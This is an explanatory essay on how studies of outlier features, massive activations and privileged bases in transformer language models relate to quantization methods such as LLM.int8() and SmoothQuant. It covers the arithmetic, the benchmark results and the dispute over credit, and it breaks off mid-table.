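# How the study of outlier features and privileged bases shaped the quantization of large language models

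## Outliers, quantization and the residual stream

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Most of its computation is matrix multiplication. It multiplies vectors that it computes for each text (the activations) by matrices that stay fixed after training (the weights). Models usually hold both in 16-bit form. Quantization means storing or computing these numbers on a coarser grid, with 8 or 4 bits, to save memory and time. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and needs at least 350 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits, according to *SmoothQuant* (Xiao, Lin and colleagues, 2023), and 8 bits would halve that. Engineers often quantize a finished model without retraining it, which is called post-training quantization. Labels such as W8A8 and W4A4 give the number of bits used for the weights (W) and the activations (A).

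Quantization works fairly well for weights but not for activations, because a few positions in each activation vector hold values far larger than the rest, and a grid wide enough for those values is too coarse for the others. Engineers handle these outliers in several ways. Mixed-precision decomposition keeps the outlying positions in 16 bits and puts only the others in 8. Smoothing divides each position by a factor and multiplies the matching weights by it. Rotation uses an orthogonal matrix to mix all the positions together, which spreads each outlier across them. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to work out what happens inside neural networks, have meanwhile studied the same outliers to learn what they are. People disagree about how much this research influenced the quantization methods, and the disagreement is hard to follow without some arithmetic and a few definitions.

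### How one large value spoils the grid

The most common recipe is absolute-maximum quantization, or absmax. Find the largest absolute value in a set of numbers $X$, divide it by the number of steps that $N$ bits allow on one side of zero, and round everything to the nearest step:

$$\Delta=\frac{\max|X|}{2^{N-1}-1},\qquad \hat X=\Delta\cdot\mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{X}{\Delta}\right)$$

For 8 bits, the denominator is 127. Tim Dettmers, lead author on an early 8-bit method, gave an example in a blog post using ten numbers like those in one token's activation vector. The first column of the table lists his numbers. The other two show their values after 8-bit rounding, first with the −67 included and then without it.

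| Original | Rounded with −67 | Rounded without −67 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | 0 | −0.10 |
| −0.23 | 0 | −0.23 |
| 0.08 | 0 | 0.08 |
| −0.38 | −0.53 | −0.38 |
| −0.28 | −0.53 | −0.28 |
| −0.29 | −0.53 | −0.28 |
| −2.11 | −2.11 | −2.11 |
| 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| −0.53 | −0.53 | −0.53 |
| −67.0 | −67.0 | (removed) |

With the −67 in the vector, the step is 67/127, or about 0.53, so most of the small values round to 0 or 0.53. Without the −67, the largest value in magnitude is −2.11, the step shrinks to about 0.017, and only two of the nine numbers come out wrong, each by 0.01. Dettmers puts the mean error at 0.12 for the vector with the outlier and 0.015 for vectors without one. For the nine numbers here, it is about 0.003. A model has dozens of layers, and the errors accumulate from one to the next. According to Dettmers, only noise remains after a few layers.

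Four bits are much worse. The denominator is then 7, the step is about 9.6, and every number except the −67 rounds to zero. Asymmetric quantization adds an offset, the zero-point, so that the grid need not centre on zero. Here the grid would run from −67 to 0.34, halving the 8-bit step to about 0.26, which helps but is far from solving the problem.

### One scale or many

The step is an example of a scale, the factor that maps real values onto the grid. A matrix can have more than one scale. The activations for a passage of text form a table with a row for each token and a column for each channel, which is one fixed position in the vector (papers also write "dimension" or "feature"). A per-tensor scale covers the whole table, a per-token scale covers one row, a per-channel scale covers one column, and a per-group scale covers a short stretch of numbers. Finer scales follow the data more closely,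 but the model has to store more of them (Wang, Mueller and colleagues, 2026, *OffQ*).

For outliers, whether the scales follow rows or columns matters more than how many scales there are. The large values sit in the same few columns for nearly every token, so nearly every row contains some. Dettmers's ten numbers all belong to one row, so the −67 would still have distorted the other nine if each token had its own scale, but not if each column had its own. Xiao and colleagues tested this on OPT-66B, an open model with 66 billion parameters, and averaged its accuracy over four benchmarks. At 16 bits it scored 69.5%. With 8-bit activations it scored 33.1% under a per-tensor scale and 32.9% under per-token scales, both close to guessing, and 69.4% under simulated per-channel scales.

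The word "simulated" is there because the hardware stands in the way. A matrix product sums over the input channels:

$$Y_{ij}=\sum_k X_{ik}W_{kj}$$

Here $i$ indexes tokens, $k$ input channels and $j$ output channels. If the scale of $X$ depends only on the token $i$, it factors out of the sum, so the chip can add up plain integers and rescale once at the end. If the scale depends on the channel $k$, each term must be rescaled before the addition. The fast integer units of current graphics processors don't support this, and Xiao and colleagues call per-channel scaling infeasible for activations. Per-channel scales would solve the problem, and smoothing is in effect a way to get their benefit without applying them inside the sum.

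### The residual stream and its axes

Rotation rests on a different fact, about the design of the transformer, the architecture of almost all large language models. A transformer keeps one running vector for each token. Every layer takes that vector, computes something from it and adds the result back:

$$h_\ell=h_{\ell-1}+F_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

Interpretability researchers call the running vector the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel. Layers pass information to one another through it, and it does no processing itself. A layer "reads" from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix, and "writes" to it by multiplying its own result by another matrix and adding the product to the stream.

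Because reading and writing are both linear, one can turn the whole stream without changing what the model computes. Let $R$ be a rotation, or any other orthogonal matrix, so that $RR^{\top}$ is the identity. Replace every stream vector $x$ by $xR$, every reading matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ by $R^{\top}W_{\text{in}}$, and every writing matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ by $W_{\text{out}}R$. Then each layer receives

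$$(xR)(R^{\top}W_{\text{in}})=xW_{\text{in}},$$

which is what it received before. The outputs of the model are identical and the numbers in its stream are completely different. A vector $(10, 0)$ turned by 45 degrees becomes about $(7.1, 7.1)$, with the same length and a smaller largest entry. In $d$ dimensions, a rotation that spreads a value evenly leaves $1/\sqrt d$ of it in each coordinate. A −67 in a vector of 4,096 entries would leave a magnitude of about 1 in each.

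Normalization complicates this argument. The model normalizes the stream before passing it to a layer, and the older method, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the coordinates and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. Both steps depend on the axes. Many newer models use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction. Once an engineer has folded its gains into the next matrix, RMSNorm only rescales the vector, and the argument holds exactly.

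Inside the layers, the choice of axes affects the result, because the model applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately. The common function ReLU, for example, sets negative numbers to zero, so it turns $(3, -1)$ into $(3, 0)$. If the vector is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes about $(2.8, 1.4)$. ReLU leaves that unchanged, and rotating it back gives $(3, -1)$ instead of $(3, 0)$. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses this contrast to explain why individual coordinates inside a feed-forward layer are more likely to mean something on their own.

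Axes that are special in this way form a privileged basis. In the 2021 framework, a basis is privileged when something in the architecture encourages features to line up with the axes. Under the test in *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a basis is not privileged if the model stays the same when a random linear map is applied to the activations and its inverse to the weights that follow. By that test the residual stream has no privileged basis, so a large feature in it should point in an arbitrary direction, spread thinly over thousands of coordinates.

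Yet the outliers sit in the same individual coordinates every time. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, took this as proof that the stream does have a privileged basis in practice, and looked for the cause in training. Since then the term has had two senses. In the architectural sense, the stream still has no privileged basis, because rotating it and adjusting the weights to match doesn't change the model's output. In the statistical sense it has one, because the trained model's activations look quite different along the coordinate axes than along random directions. Rotation methods depend on both facts, because they need to spread the outliers across coordinates without changing the output.

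Ordinary meaning also seems to line up with a language model's axes slightly more than chance would predict, though this effect is much weaker than the outliers. In November 2026, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, compared a small model, Pythia-160M, with others by pairing each coordinate of one model with its best-correlated coordinate in the other. The average correlation was 0.27 on the models' own axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The gap is tiny, but it had the same sign in all 12 pairs. Rotations that the researchers optimized for the purpose gave higher correlations than the native axes, hence the "partially" in the title.

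### Kurtosis

To detect a privileged basis without picking a threshold for "large", Elhage and colleagues used kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails of a distribution are:

$$\kappa=\frac{\mathbb E\left[(x-\mu)^4\right]}{\left(\mathbb E\left[(x-\mu)^2\right]\right)^2}$$

The averages are taken over the coordinates of one token's vector, and $\mu$ is the mean of those coordinates. Because of the fourth power, one distant value can dominate the result. A Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution has a kurtosis of 3. Dettmers's ten numbers have a kurtosis of about 8, the highest possible for ten numbers. In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) calculate that with a single dominant channel, the maximum kurtosis grows in proportion to the width of the vector, so it can reach the thousands in a real model. They measured 1,657 in the hidden states of a model with outliers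 and 3.1 in one they had trained to avoid them.

The benchmark is a kurtosis of 3 because that is the value for a Gaussian, and activations should be Gaussian if the model stores every feature along a random direction. The coordinates of a random direction in a high-dimensional space behave like independent draws from a Gaussian, and a sum of Gaussians is also Gaussian. A higher kurtosis therefore indicates a privileged basis in the statistical sense. A kurtosis of 3 does not rule one out, since a model whose features have Gaussian strengths could show the same value on privileged axes. As a check, Elhage and colleagues applied a random rotation to activations with very heavy tails and got a kurtosis of almost exactly 3.

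### Three things that papers call outliers

An outlier feature is a fixed dimension of the hidden state, or channel, whose values are very large across many tokens and layers. In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) counted a dimension as an outlier if its values reached a magnitude of 6.0 in at least 25% of the layers and at 6% of the token positions. In a 6.7-billion-parameter model, they found about 150,000 outlier values per sequence, all in only six dimensions.

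A massive activation is a single number at a particular token. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) loosely defines it as one whose magnitude is above both 100 and roughly 1,000 times the median of the hidden state. In the open model LLaMA2-7B, the largest was about 2,600, against a median of 0.2. These values appeared in only two dimensions, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break, so a passage never had more than four of them in a given layer.

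The evidence is mixed on whether massive activations are just larger outlier features. Sun and colleagues applied the 2022 criteria to LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B and found 10 and 25 outlier features, respectively, none in a dimension that held massive activations. The result is clear, but the two models are closely related, and it may not hold for all others. In GPT-2 Medium, Kaul and colleagues found channels with outliers at every token position and the most extreme values at the first token, which looks more like an overlap between the two phenomena.

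Attention is the mechanism by which each token draws information from earlier ones, using weights that add up to 1. An attention sink is a token, usually the first one or a punctuation mark, that receives much of this weight while contributing little content. In GPT-2 Medium, the first token took 52% of all attention. Sinks and massive activations often involve the same tokens, but they can be separated. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) changed how a model normalizes its residual stream and could suppress the massive activations while the sinks stayed.

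Outlier features and massive activations affect quantization differently. An outlier feature puts a large number in most rows of the activation table, so giving each token its own scale doesn't isolate it. A massive activation reduces precision only in its own row if each row has its own scale, but in every row if the whole tensor shares one. In LLaMA2-7B, each vector has 4,096 entries, and normalization (ignoring learned gains) scales it to a length of 64 before it enters a layer. The value of 2,600 is therefore at most 64 when it reaches the quantizer. With a shared scale, that is still large enough to set a step of about 0.5 for every token in the passage, much as the −67 did for its neighbours.

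Papers often conflate fixed-channel outliers with massive activations. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) uses "activation outliers" and "massive activations" as names for the same values. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) uses "activation outliers" for extreme values at first tokens and at tokens with little meaning, which are massive activations by the 2024 definition. Wang and colleagues cite work on both kinds as evidence of one "structured" outlier. *G²PTQ* (2026), another quantization paper, distinguishes the two. To tell whether a study of outliers influenced a given method, a reader first has to check which kind the study examined.

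Both kinds persist in recent models. *OCGQuant* (2026) documents the column-shaped bands in the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) found massive activations in 20 of 24 recent open checkpoints, with peaks ranging from the hundreds in some Qwen3.5 models to about 700,000 in the largest Gemma 3 model measured. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (Su, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found them in models of up to 397 billion parameters that replace most of the usual attention layers with a kind that takes less compute. Massive activations still occur in only a few tokens. By the stricter test in *SignRot* (2026), which requires a token's largest channel to outweigh all its others combined, models of up to 13 billion parameters have at most about three such tokens per sequence,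 in two to six layers.

### Analysis, engineering and who gets the credit

Much of the dispute over credit is about whether a paper's work was descriptive analysis, mechanistic analysis or engineering. Descriptive analysis measures where outliers occur, how large they are and what breaks when they are removed. Mechanistic analysis explains which components or training steps produce them and what function they serve. The name comes from mechanistic interpretability, which Elhage and colleagues compared in 2021 to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. Engineering, in this dispute, means finding methods through error measurement, algebra, optimization and hardware limits, without explaining why outliers exist.

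For example, a description of LLaMA2-7B might note that dimensions 1415 and 2533 hold enormous values at the first token. Sun and colleagues went on in 2026 to identify a mechanism, tracing the values to one feed-forward block in the second layer and showing how its weights amplify a particular input direction. An engineer could ignore both findings, try several ways of scaling the activations and keep whichever lost the least accuracy.

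Some papers are hard to classify as either interpretability or quantization research. Dettmers and colleagues call their study of outliers a "descriptive analysis" and write that understanding the outliers made their 8-bit method possible, but their paper's main product is a procedure for multiplying matrices. Xiao and colleagues began by plotting the activations of a layer that quantized badly and saw that the large values stayed in the same columns. That plot could count as either analysis or debugging. Chen and colleagues divide earlier work into an interpretability line and a quantization line, which they call "largely separate", and put the 2022 paper by Dettmers and colleagues at the head of the interpretability line. Someone who classifies that paper as quantization research will reach a different conclusion about how much each line owes to the other.

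There are three competing views of how the study of outliers and the development of quantization methods influenced each other. The first is that analysis made the methods possible, because engineers could not have built them before someone had measured where the outliers sit and how much depends on them. The second is that the methods came from engineering, because rounding errors, algebra and hardware limits lead to the same methods without any theory of outliers. The third is that the influence ran the other way, because quantization researchers revealed the outliers and so gave interpretability researchers the question of why a model's largest values line up with its axes.

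## The case that analysis of outliers made the methods possible

The best evidence for the first view comes from the people who built the early methods. In their abstract, Dettmers and colleagues credit their 8-bit method, LLM.int8(), to an understanding of the outliers, and later in the paper they write that "appropriately modeling outliers is critical to effective quantization". A year earlier, in *Understanding and Overcoming the Challenges of Efficient Transformer Quantization*, Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2021) had introduced three remedies for a failing 8-bit model with the words "Motivated by our findings".

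The argument is that an engineer could not have designed mixed-precision decomposition just from seeing an 8-bit model lose accuracy and working out that the grid was too coarse. The engineer also had to know that the large values stay in a few fixed columns, because otherwise there would be no small part of the matrix to keep in 16 bits, and that the model depends on those values, because otherwise clipping them would take less computation. Neither fact follows from the arithmetic of rounding. Researchers had to measure both in trained models, and by the middle of 2021 some who were not working on quantization had done so in small ones.

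### Outlier dimensions in BERT

Those small models were mostly BERT and its relatives. BERT, which Google released in 2018, is a transformer that learns by predicting missing words. Its base version has 110 million parameters and 12 layers, and represents each token as a vector of 768 entries. RoBERTa is a later model of the same design, trained for longer.

Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2020), in *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, examined about 3.7 million token vectors from BERT-base and found that dimension 557 held the smallest value in 96.6% of them. In RoBERTa-base, dimension 588 held the largest value in every vector, and dimension 77 held the smallest in 88% of them. The same dimensions stood out in the positional embeddings, the vectors that encode each token's position in the sequence. So they trained one RoBERTa model from scratch with positional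 embeddings and another without, and outliers appeared only in the first. But the second model had a perplexity of 354, against 4.3 for the first (perplexity is roughly the number of words a model is undecided between, so lower is better). The result is therefore not strong evidence that positional embeddings cause outliers, since a model that poor might lack them for other reasons.

In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) found the same phenomenon by examining the weights. Each BERT layer ends in a LayerNorm, which has a learned gain and bias for every dimension. They searched for dimensions where both the gain and the bias were at least three standard deviations from the mean in at least half of the layers. BERT-base had two, 308 and 381. They then set the gains and biases of those two dimensions to zero throughout the model, which changed 48 of its 110 million parameters.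 The model's loss on held-out text rose from 2.30 to 4.53. Doing the same to two random dimensions left the loss at about 2.3.

As a control, which later studies often skipped, they also zeroed the largest biases in the model regardless of position. This raised the loss to 3.42, compared with 4.53 for zeroing the outliers, so size alone doesn't explain the damage. Part of it comes from the outliers occupying the same position in layer after layer, a property that a quantizer can also exploit.

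The effect carried over to GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. Kovaleva and colleagues disabled both dimensions in a model they had already fine-tuned (trained further) on MNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, and accuracy fell by 27.9 points. When they disabled the dimensions before fine-tuning, no task lost more than 2.9 points. The model evidently can learn to do without these dimensions, but it has no chance to in post-training quantization, which involves no retraining.

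Luo and colleagues seem to contradict this. They also set the outliers to zero, but found no loss on three supervised tasks and a gain of about one point on a test of telling word senses apart. The results probably differ because the two teams intervened at different points. For the word-sense test, Luo and colleagues zeroed entries in vectors that the model had already produced. Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed them inside the model, which affected every later layer. Zeroing them in the last layer alone had little effect. Rounding errors also occur inside the model, so the experiment by Kovaleva and colleagues is the relevant one for quantization.

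Timkey and van Schijndel, also in 2021, found that one to three "rogue" dimensions dominate the usual measures of similarity between a model's vectors, and that these are often not the dimensions that matter most to the model's behaviour. A large value therefore does not prove that a dimension is important, and each case has to be tested.

A year later, *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* (Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) went furthest towards a mechanism. The researchers first repeated the removal experiment over five fine-tuning runs, and BERT's accuracy on MNLI fell from 84.5% to 58.4%. For RoBERTa they used dimensions 77 and 588, the same two that Luo and colleagues had identified by a different method. They found that the values in the outlier dimensions rise and fall with a token's frequency in the training text. They also found that removing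 the outliers eliminated a pattern in which most tokens attend to the same few others, typically punctuation and the markers that BERT's input format adds.

Puccetti and colleagues tested whether token frequency causes outliers by training three smaller BERT models on differently prepared text. In two of them, removing the worst outlier lowered the MNLI score by 12.7 and 31.8 points. In the third, trained on text in which many common words had been replaced with rare ones, it lowered the score by 2.4 points. They concede that the altered text also produced a worse model overall (76.8% against 79.6% for the best of the three), which could account for some of the difference.

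None of this work aimed to make models smaller. Kovaleva and colleagues suggested that their result could help guard against sabotage by someone who alters a handful of weights, improve pruning (the removal of unneeded weights), and choose better starting values for training. They did not mention quantization. By 2022, Puccetti and colleagues gave quantization as a practical reason for studying outliers, but they were citing existing quantization papers.

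### From a failing 8-bit BERT to grouped scales

Bondarenko and colleagues, who worked at the chip company Qualcomm, started from a failure of 8-bit quantization. BERT-base's average score over eight GLUE tasks fell from 83.06 at full precision to 71.03 with weights and activations in 8 bits. Quantizing only the weights gave 83.23, so the drop came from quantizing the activations.

To find out which activations lowered the score when quantized, they ran a leave-one-out test, quantizing every kind of activation except one and checking which exemption restored the score. The table gives their results on MNLI and on QNLI, where the model judges whether a sentence answers a question.

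| Activations left in full precision | MNLI | QNLI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.67 | 50.74 |
| Input to the attention softmax | 42.54 | 51.84 |
| Sum of the embeddings | 46.82 | 51.22 |
| Output of self-attention | 46.57 | 50.98 |
| Output of the attention softmax | 50.35 | 50.23 |
| Residual sum after the feed-forward layer | 82.56 | 89.73 |
| All | 84.91 | 91.58 |

Leaving the residual sum unquantized, where a layer adds its feed-forward result back to the stream, recovered nearly all of the lost performance. Doing this in just two of the twelve layers, the 10th and 11th, brought the MNLI score back to 81.24.

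They then looked at the numbers themselves. In the 11th layer, the output of the feed-forward block had a far wider range than its input, so a single quantization grid for their sum was either too coarse for the small values or too narrow to cover the large ones. The large values appeared in the same few dimensions from passage to passage.

Two of their remedies use this directly. The first keeps the affected activations in 16 bits, which applies to 36 of the model's 161 activation quantizers and brings the GLUE average to 82.43. The second divides the channels into $K$ groups and gives each group its own scale:

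$$Y_{ij}\approx t\sum_{g=1}^{K}s_g\sum_{k\in g}X^{(8)}_{ik}W^{(8)}_{kj}$$

Here $X^{(8)}$ and $W^{(8)}$ are the 8-bit integers, $s_g$ is the scale of group $g$, and $t$ is the scale of the weights (the zero-points are left out). A separate scale for every channel would require the chip to do 768 rescalings for each output. Using $K$ groups reduces this to $K$ rescalings, and six groups gave an average of 82.45.

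Grouping works better if the outliers share a group. Bondarenko and colleagues therefore ran sample text through the model, sorted the channels by range and divided the sorted list into groups. With three groups, sorting raised MNLI from 76.43 to 80.64 and QNLI from 80.74 to 91.07. This gain is close to a direct measure of how much the outliers' fixed position helps, since sorting on sample text would be useless if the outliers moved between channels. With six groups the gain was smaller, under a point on MNLI and just over one on QNLI, because the finer scales had already recovered much of the lost accuracy.

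Their third remedy requires no knowledge of outliers. They fine-tuned the model with simulated rounding so it could adapt to the coarse grid, and it reached 83.26 with one scale per tensor, the best of the three scores. However, this method requires labelled data and a training run, which is tolerable for a model of BERT's size but very expensive for one a thousand times larger.

In an appendix, Bondarenko and colleagues asked why the outliers exist. In one attention head of the 11th layer, most tokens attended to the separator token, which marks the end of a sentence, and a few dimensions determined this pattern. In a 2019 interpretability study, Clark and colleagues had argued that a head attends to the separator when its function does not apply to the input. Bondarenko and colleagues hypothesized that the outliers allow heads to be inactive in this way. They built a method on this mechanistic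 hypothesis in 2023, but none of the three remedies of 2021 depends on it.

### LLM.int8() step by step

Dettmers and colleagues set out to run models of up to 175 billion parameters in 8 bits with no retraining. Mixed-precision decomposition, their main device, works on one matrix product at a time. The procedure scans the activation table and collects in a set $O$ every column that contains a value of magnitude 6 or more. It multiplies those columns by the matching rows of the weight matrix in 16 bits. The remaining columns go onto an 8-bit grid, with a scale $s_i$ for each token and $t_j$ for each output channel, and the chip multiplies them as integers. Adding the two results gives the output:

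$$Y_{ij}\approx\sum_{k\in O}X_{ik}W_{kj}\;+\;s_i\,t_j\sum_{k\notin O}X^{(8)}_{ik}W^{(8)}_{kj}$$

A matrix product is a sum over $k$, so splitting it into two sums adds no error, and 8-bit rounding affects only the second. In Dettmers's ten-number example, the −67 moves into the first sum and the other nine numbers are rounded on the fine grid. The formula resembles the Qualcomm grouping, with two groups, one of which stays in 16 bits.

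Multiplying the outlier columns in 16 bits and the rest in 8 is practical only because the outliers are concentrated in a few dimensions. The 6.7-billion-parameter model has only six outlier dimensions out of 4,096, so more than 99% of the multiplication stays in 8 bits. If the model's 150,000 large values had been scattered at random, a large share of all columns would have contained at least one, and the procedure would have used 16 bits for all of those columns. It is hard to dispute that the method depended on analysis of outliers here, because nobody could have deduced the six dimensions from the design of the transformer.

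Dettmers and colleagues also measured how outliers change with scale, in models from three software frameworks with up to 13 billion parameters. Between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters, the share of layers with outliers rose from 65% to 100%, and the share of token positions affected rose from 35% to 75%. Ordinary 8-bit methods began to fail at the same point. Dettmers reports that the outliers also grew in magnitude, from about 15 in a 6-billion-parameter model to about 60 at 13 billion. The share of affected layers jumped suddenly when plotted against model size but changed smoothly when plotted against perplexity. Other researchers have since disputed the 6.7-billion threshold, and *Outliers and Calibration Sets have Diminishing Effect on Quantization of Modern LLMs* (2024) treats the failure of simple rounding above that size as a problem of older models. But for the models of 2022, the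 measurement explained why methods that had worked on small transformers failed on large ones.

Dettmers and colleagues then ran a removal test like the one on BERT. When they set the outlier dimensions, at most seven, to zero, the model's perplexity rose by 600% to 1,000%, compared with 0.1% for seven random dimensions. Removing the outliers also reduced the average largest attention weight from about 40% to about 20%.

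The contrast is large but slightly unfair, because the random dimensions matched the outliers only in number, not in size. Ordinary values in these models mostly stay between −3.5 and 3.5, so deleting a dimension with values around −60 disturbs the computation far more, whatever its function. Kovaleva and colleagues had controlled for magnitude and still found an effect, but a smaller one. Dettmers and colleagues also conclude that even tiny errors in the outliers do great harm, but a test that removes the outliers altogether can't establish that. With absmax rounding, the largest value in a row is preserved anyway. The test does rule out the simplest remedy, which is to delete the outliers and quantize the rest.

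LLM.int8() spread quickly. A machine with eight 24-gigabyte consumer graphics cards can hold OPT-66B at 16 bits and OPT-175B with LLM.int8(), though the method's extra steps make it slower than 16-bit arithmetic on many models. Hugging Face, which maintains a widely used library for running open models, had just finished training BLOOM-176B with the BigScience community and wanted to run it on fewer processors. The company joined the research and then offered LLM.int8() for all the models in its library.

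### How much of the gain came from the outliers

LLM.int8() combines decomposition with a finer set of scales. Giving each column of the weight matrix its own scale is a standard engineering step that requires no knowledge of outliers. Dettmers and colleagues tested the two techniques separately, so their perplexity results for the 13-billion-parameter model give a rough estimate of how much each contributed.

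| Method | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Full precision | 12.45 |
| 8-bit, one scale per token | 16.49 |
| 8-bit, one scale per token and per weight column | 16.48 |
| 8-bit, one scale per token, with decomposition | 12.46 |

At 13 billion parameters, rounding raises perplexity by 4.04 points. Finer scales alone remove 0.01 of that increase, and decomposition removes 4.03. Nearly all of the recovery at this size therefore comes from the part of the method that depends on outliers, although Dettmers writes in his blog post that the method needs both parts to recover full performance across the range of model sizes.

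That is the strongest number in favour of the first view, but other engineering options did better than the second and third rows of the table suggest. Nearly all the outlier features are one-sided, always positive or always negative, so a grid with a zero-point wastes much less of its range on them. Dettmers and colleagues found that this simple change worked well up to 6.7 billion parameters and failed at 13 billion. A rival method, ZeroQuant, used scales for small groups of numbers and quantized a 20-billion-parameter model to 8 bits without loss, though this required custom code for the graphics processor. Decomposition was therefore one of several solutions at that size, although it was Dettmers and colleagues who went on to 176 billion.

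The table shows the effect of removing decomposition, but it also can't show whether somebody would have thought of decomposition without studying outliers first. They might have done so, for instance, by testing which columns hurt performance most when quantized, much as Bondarenko and colleagues had done with activations.

The threshold of 6 makes it even harder to separate the analysis of outliers from the design of the quantizer. Dettmers and colleagues chose it because perplexity stopped degrading once they kept every feature of that magnitude or more in 16 bits. They set the other parts of their definition, minimums of a quarter of the layers and 6% of token positions, so that their smallest model would have exactly one outlier. The analysis did guide the quantizer, but its definition of an outlier was already based partly on quantization results.

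### Description without explanation

A more serious objection to crediting interpretability in particular is that Dettmers and colleagues used descriptive analysis. They did not know why the outliers exist or what the model does with them. Neither did Kovaleva and colleagues, who wrote that it was unclear why these features emerge.

Dettmers offered an explanation for the outliers in a blog post, which he calls "a more speculative version of the paper", and he asks readers to take its additional findings with a grain of salt. On his account, a transformer has two streams of processing. One builds up features that help to explain the input, and the other uses outliers to remove features that are irrelevant in context. Suppose that a token's vector is (0, 1, −60, 4), where −60 is the outlier. An output that multiplies every entry by −1 and adds the results gets 55. An output that multiplies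 the outlier by +1 instead gets −65. Softmax, the function that turns scores into shares adding up to 1, then gives the second output almost nothing. Changing one sign is therefore enough to switch an output off, provided that every layer uses the same dimension for the large number. Dettmers thinks this is why the layers of a large model settle on the same few dimensions.

This explanation is attractive, and it would account for the coordination across layers that Kovaleva and colleagues had noticed in BERT, but LLM.int8() works whether or not it is true. The formula selects columns only by whether they contain a value of 6 or more, so it would give the same output if the outliers stored positions, marked common words or did nothing useful. Similarly, the grouped scales of Bondarenko and colleagues did not depend on their separator hypothesis. Both of these early methods relied on knowing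 where the outliers were and did not need an explanation of the mechanism behind them.

There is also some reason to discount the developers' own accounts. Dettmers recalls pitching the paper in two ways at a conference, one about quantization and the other about outliers that change how transformers work. He came away thinking that quantization research is like printers, which nobody cares about as long as they work. That experience gave him a motive to emphasize the outliers. The paper's perplexity table is better evidence than its abstract, and it supports the same conclusion.

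### Did the builders know the BERT studies?

The dates are consistent with interpretability coming first and quantization following. Luo and colleagues posted their paper in November 2020, Kovaleva and colleagues in May 2021, and Bondarenko and colleagues in September 2021. LLM.int8() appeared in August 2022.

The citations support this case less well. Bondarenko and colleagues cite neither Luo nor Kovaleva. They do draw on an interpretability study by Clark and colleagues, but it concerns attention, and they use it for the hypothesis in their appendix. They found the outliers by tracing an error.

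It is less clear whether the BERT-era studies led to LLM.int8(). The revised version of the paper cites all four and presents itself as extending that work to larger scale. But the paragraph that does so also cites a paper from September 2022, a month after the first version came out, so at least part of it dates from the revision. It therefore can't show that Dettmers and colleagues knew of the BERT studies when they devised the decomposition. The blog post mentions no earlier work on outliers and refers to "emergent features that I found in transformers at scale".

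Quantization research therefore seems to owe little directly to the BERT studies. Luo's, Kovaleva's and Bondarenko's teams found the outliers within ten months of one another, through activations, weights and rounding errors respectively, and Kovaleva and colleagues describe Luo's study as independent of their own. Anyone who looked closely at a transformer's numbers would probably have found outliers this conspicuous, so quantization researchers could have managed without the interpretability papers. It is much harder to see how they could have arrived at decomposition without their own analysis of the outliers.

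## The case that engineering made the methods possible

On the second view, all that quantization needed from the study of outliers was the finding that large values stay in fixed channels. A plot of one layer's activations in a large model, with tokens along one axis and channels along the other, shows these values as a few tall ridges running the whole length of the token axis. The rest came from the algebra of matrix products, from what graphics processors can multiply quickly, and from trying settings until the error was small. Engineers have no use for a theory of why the ridges exist, and they would have found them through ordinary debugging anyway.

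SmoothQuant, by Xiao and colleagues, is the best example because one can derive it from a hardware limit and that single fact.

### What an integer kernel can rescale

A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a graphics processor. The fast kernels for 8-bit matrix products multiply many pairs of integers in parallel, add the results into 32-bit totals, and rescale each total when it is complete. This works for the scales of tokens and output channels, but a kernel would have to apply the scale of an input channel to each term inside the sum. For a vector of 4,096 entries, that means 4,096 rescalings per output instead of one. The slowdown is greater than this count suggests because, according to Xiao and colleagues, these kernels get their speed from a long unbroken run of multiply-and-add instructions on specialized units, and slower instructions, such as a conversion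 between number formats, break the run.

Engineers could learn this without studying outliers. *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (Nagel, Amjad and colleagues, 2021), a general guide from Qualcomm, gave the same reason for avoiding separate activation scales per channel three months before the company's study of BERT came out. Outliers happen to vary across channels, the one dimension that the kernel can't rescale.

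### From the limit to smoothing

If the kernel can't apply a channel's factor during the multiplication, an engineer can apply it beforehand. For any positive number $s_k$,

$$X_{ik}W_{kj}=\frac{X_{ik}}{s_k}\cdot s_kW_{kj},$$

so dividing each activation channel by a factor, and multiplying the matching row of weights by it, leaves every output as it was. The weights are fixed, so this multiplication happens once, before anyone runs the model. The division is usually free as well. Activations mostly reach a matrix product from a normalization step that already multiplies each channel by a learned gain, and the engineer can divide that gain by $s_k$ in advance.

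That leaves the choice of $s_k$. Setting it to the channel's largest activation gives all activation channels the same maximum, but it moves the outliers wholesale into the weights. Setting it to one over the channel's largest weight evens out the weights and leaves the activations hard to quantize. Xiao and colleagues found that accuracy suffered badly at both extremes, so they put a dial between them:

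$$s_k=\frac{\max|X_k|^{\alpha}}{\max|W_k|^{1-\alpha}}$$

$X_k$ is column $k$ of the activations, $W_k$ is the row of weights that multiplies it, and the strength $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1. The table shows the calculation for two channels at $\alpha=0.5$, where the factor is the square root of the ratio of the largest activation to the largest weight.

| | Outlier channel | Ordinary channel |
|---|---|---|
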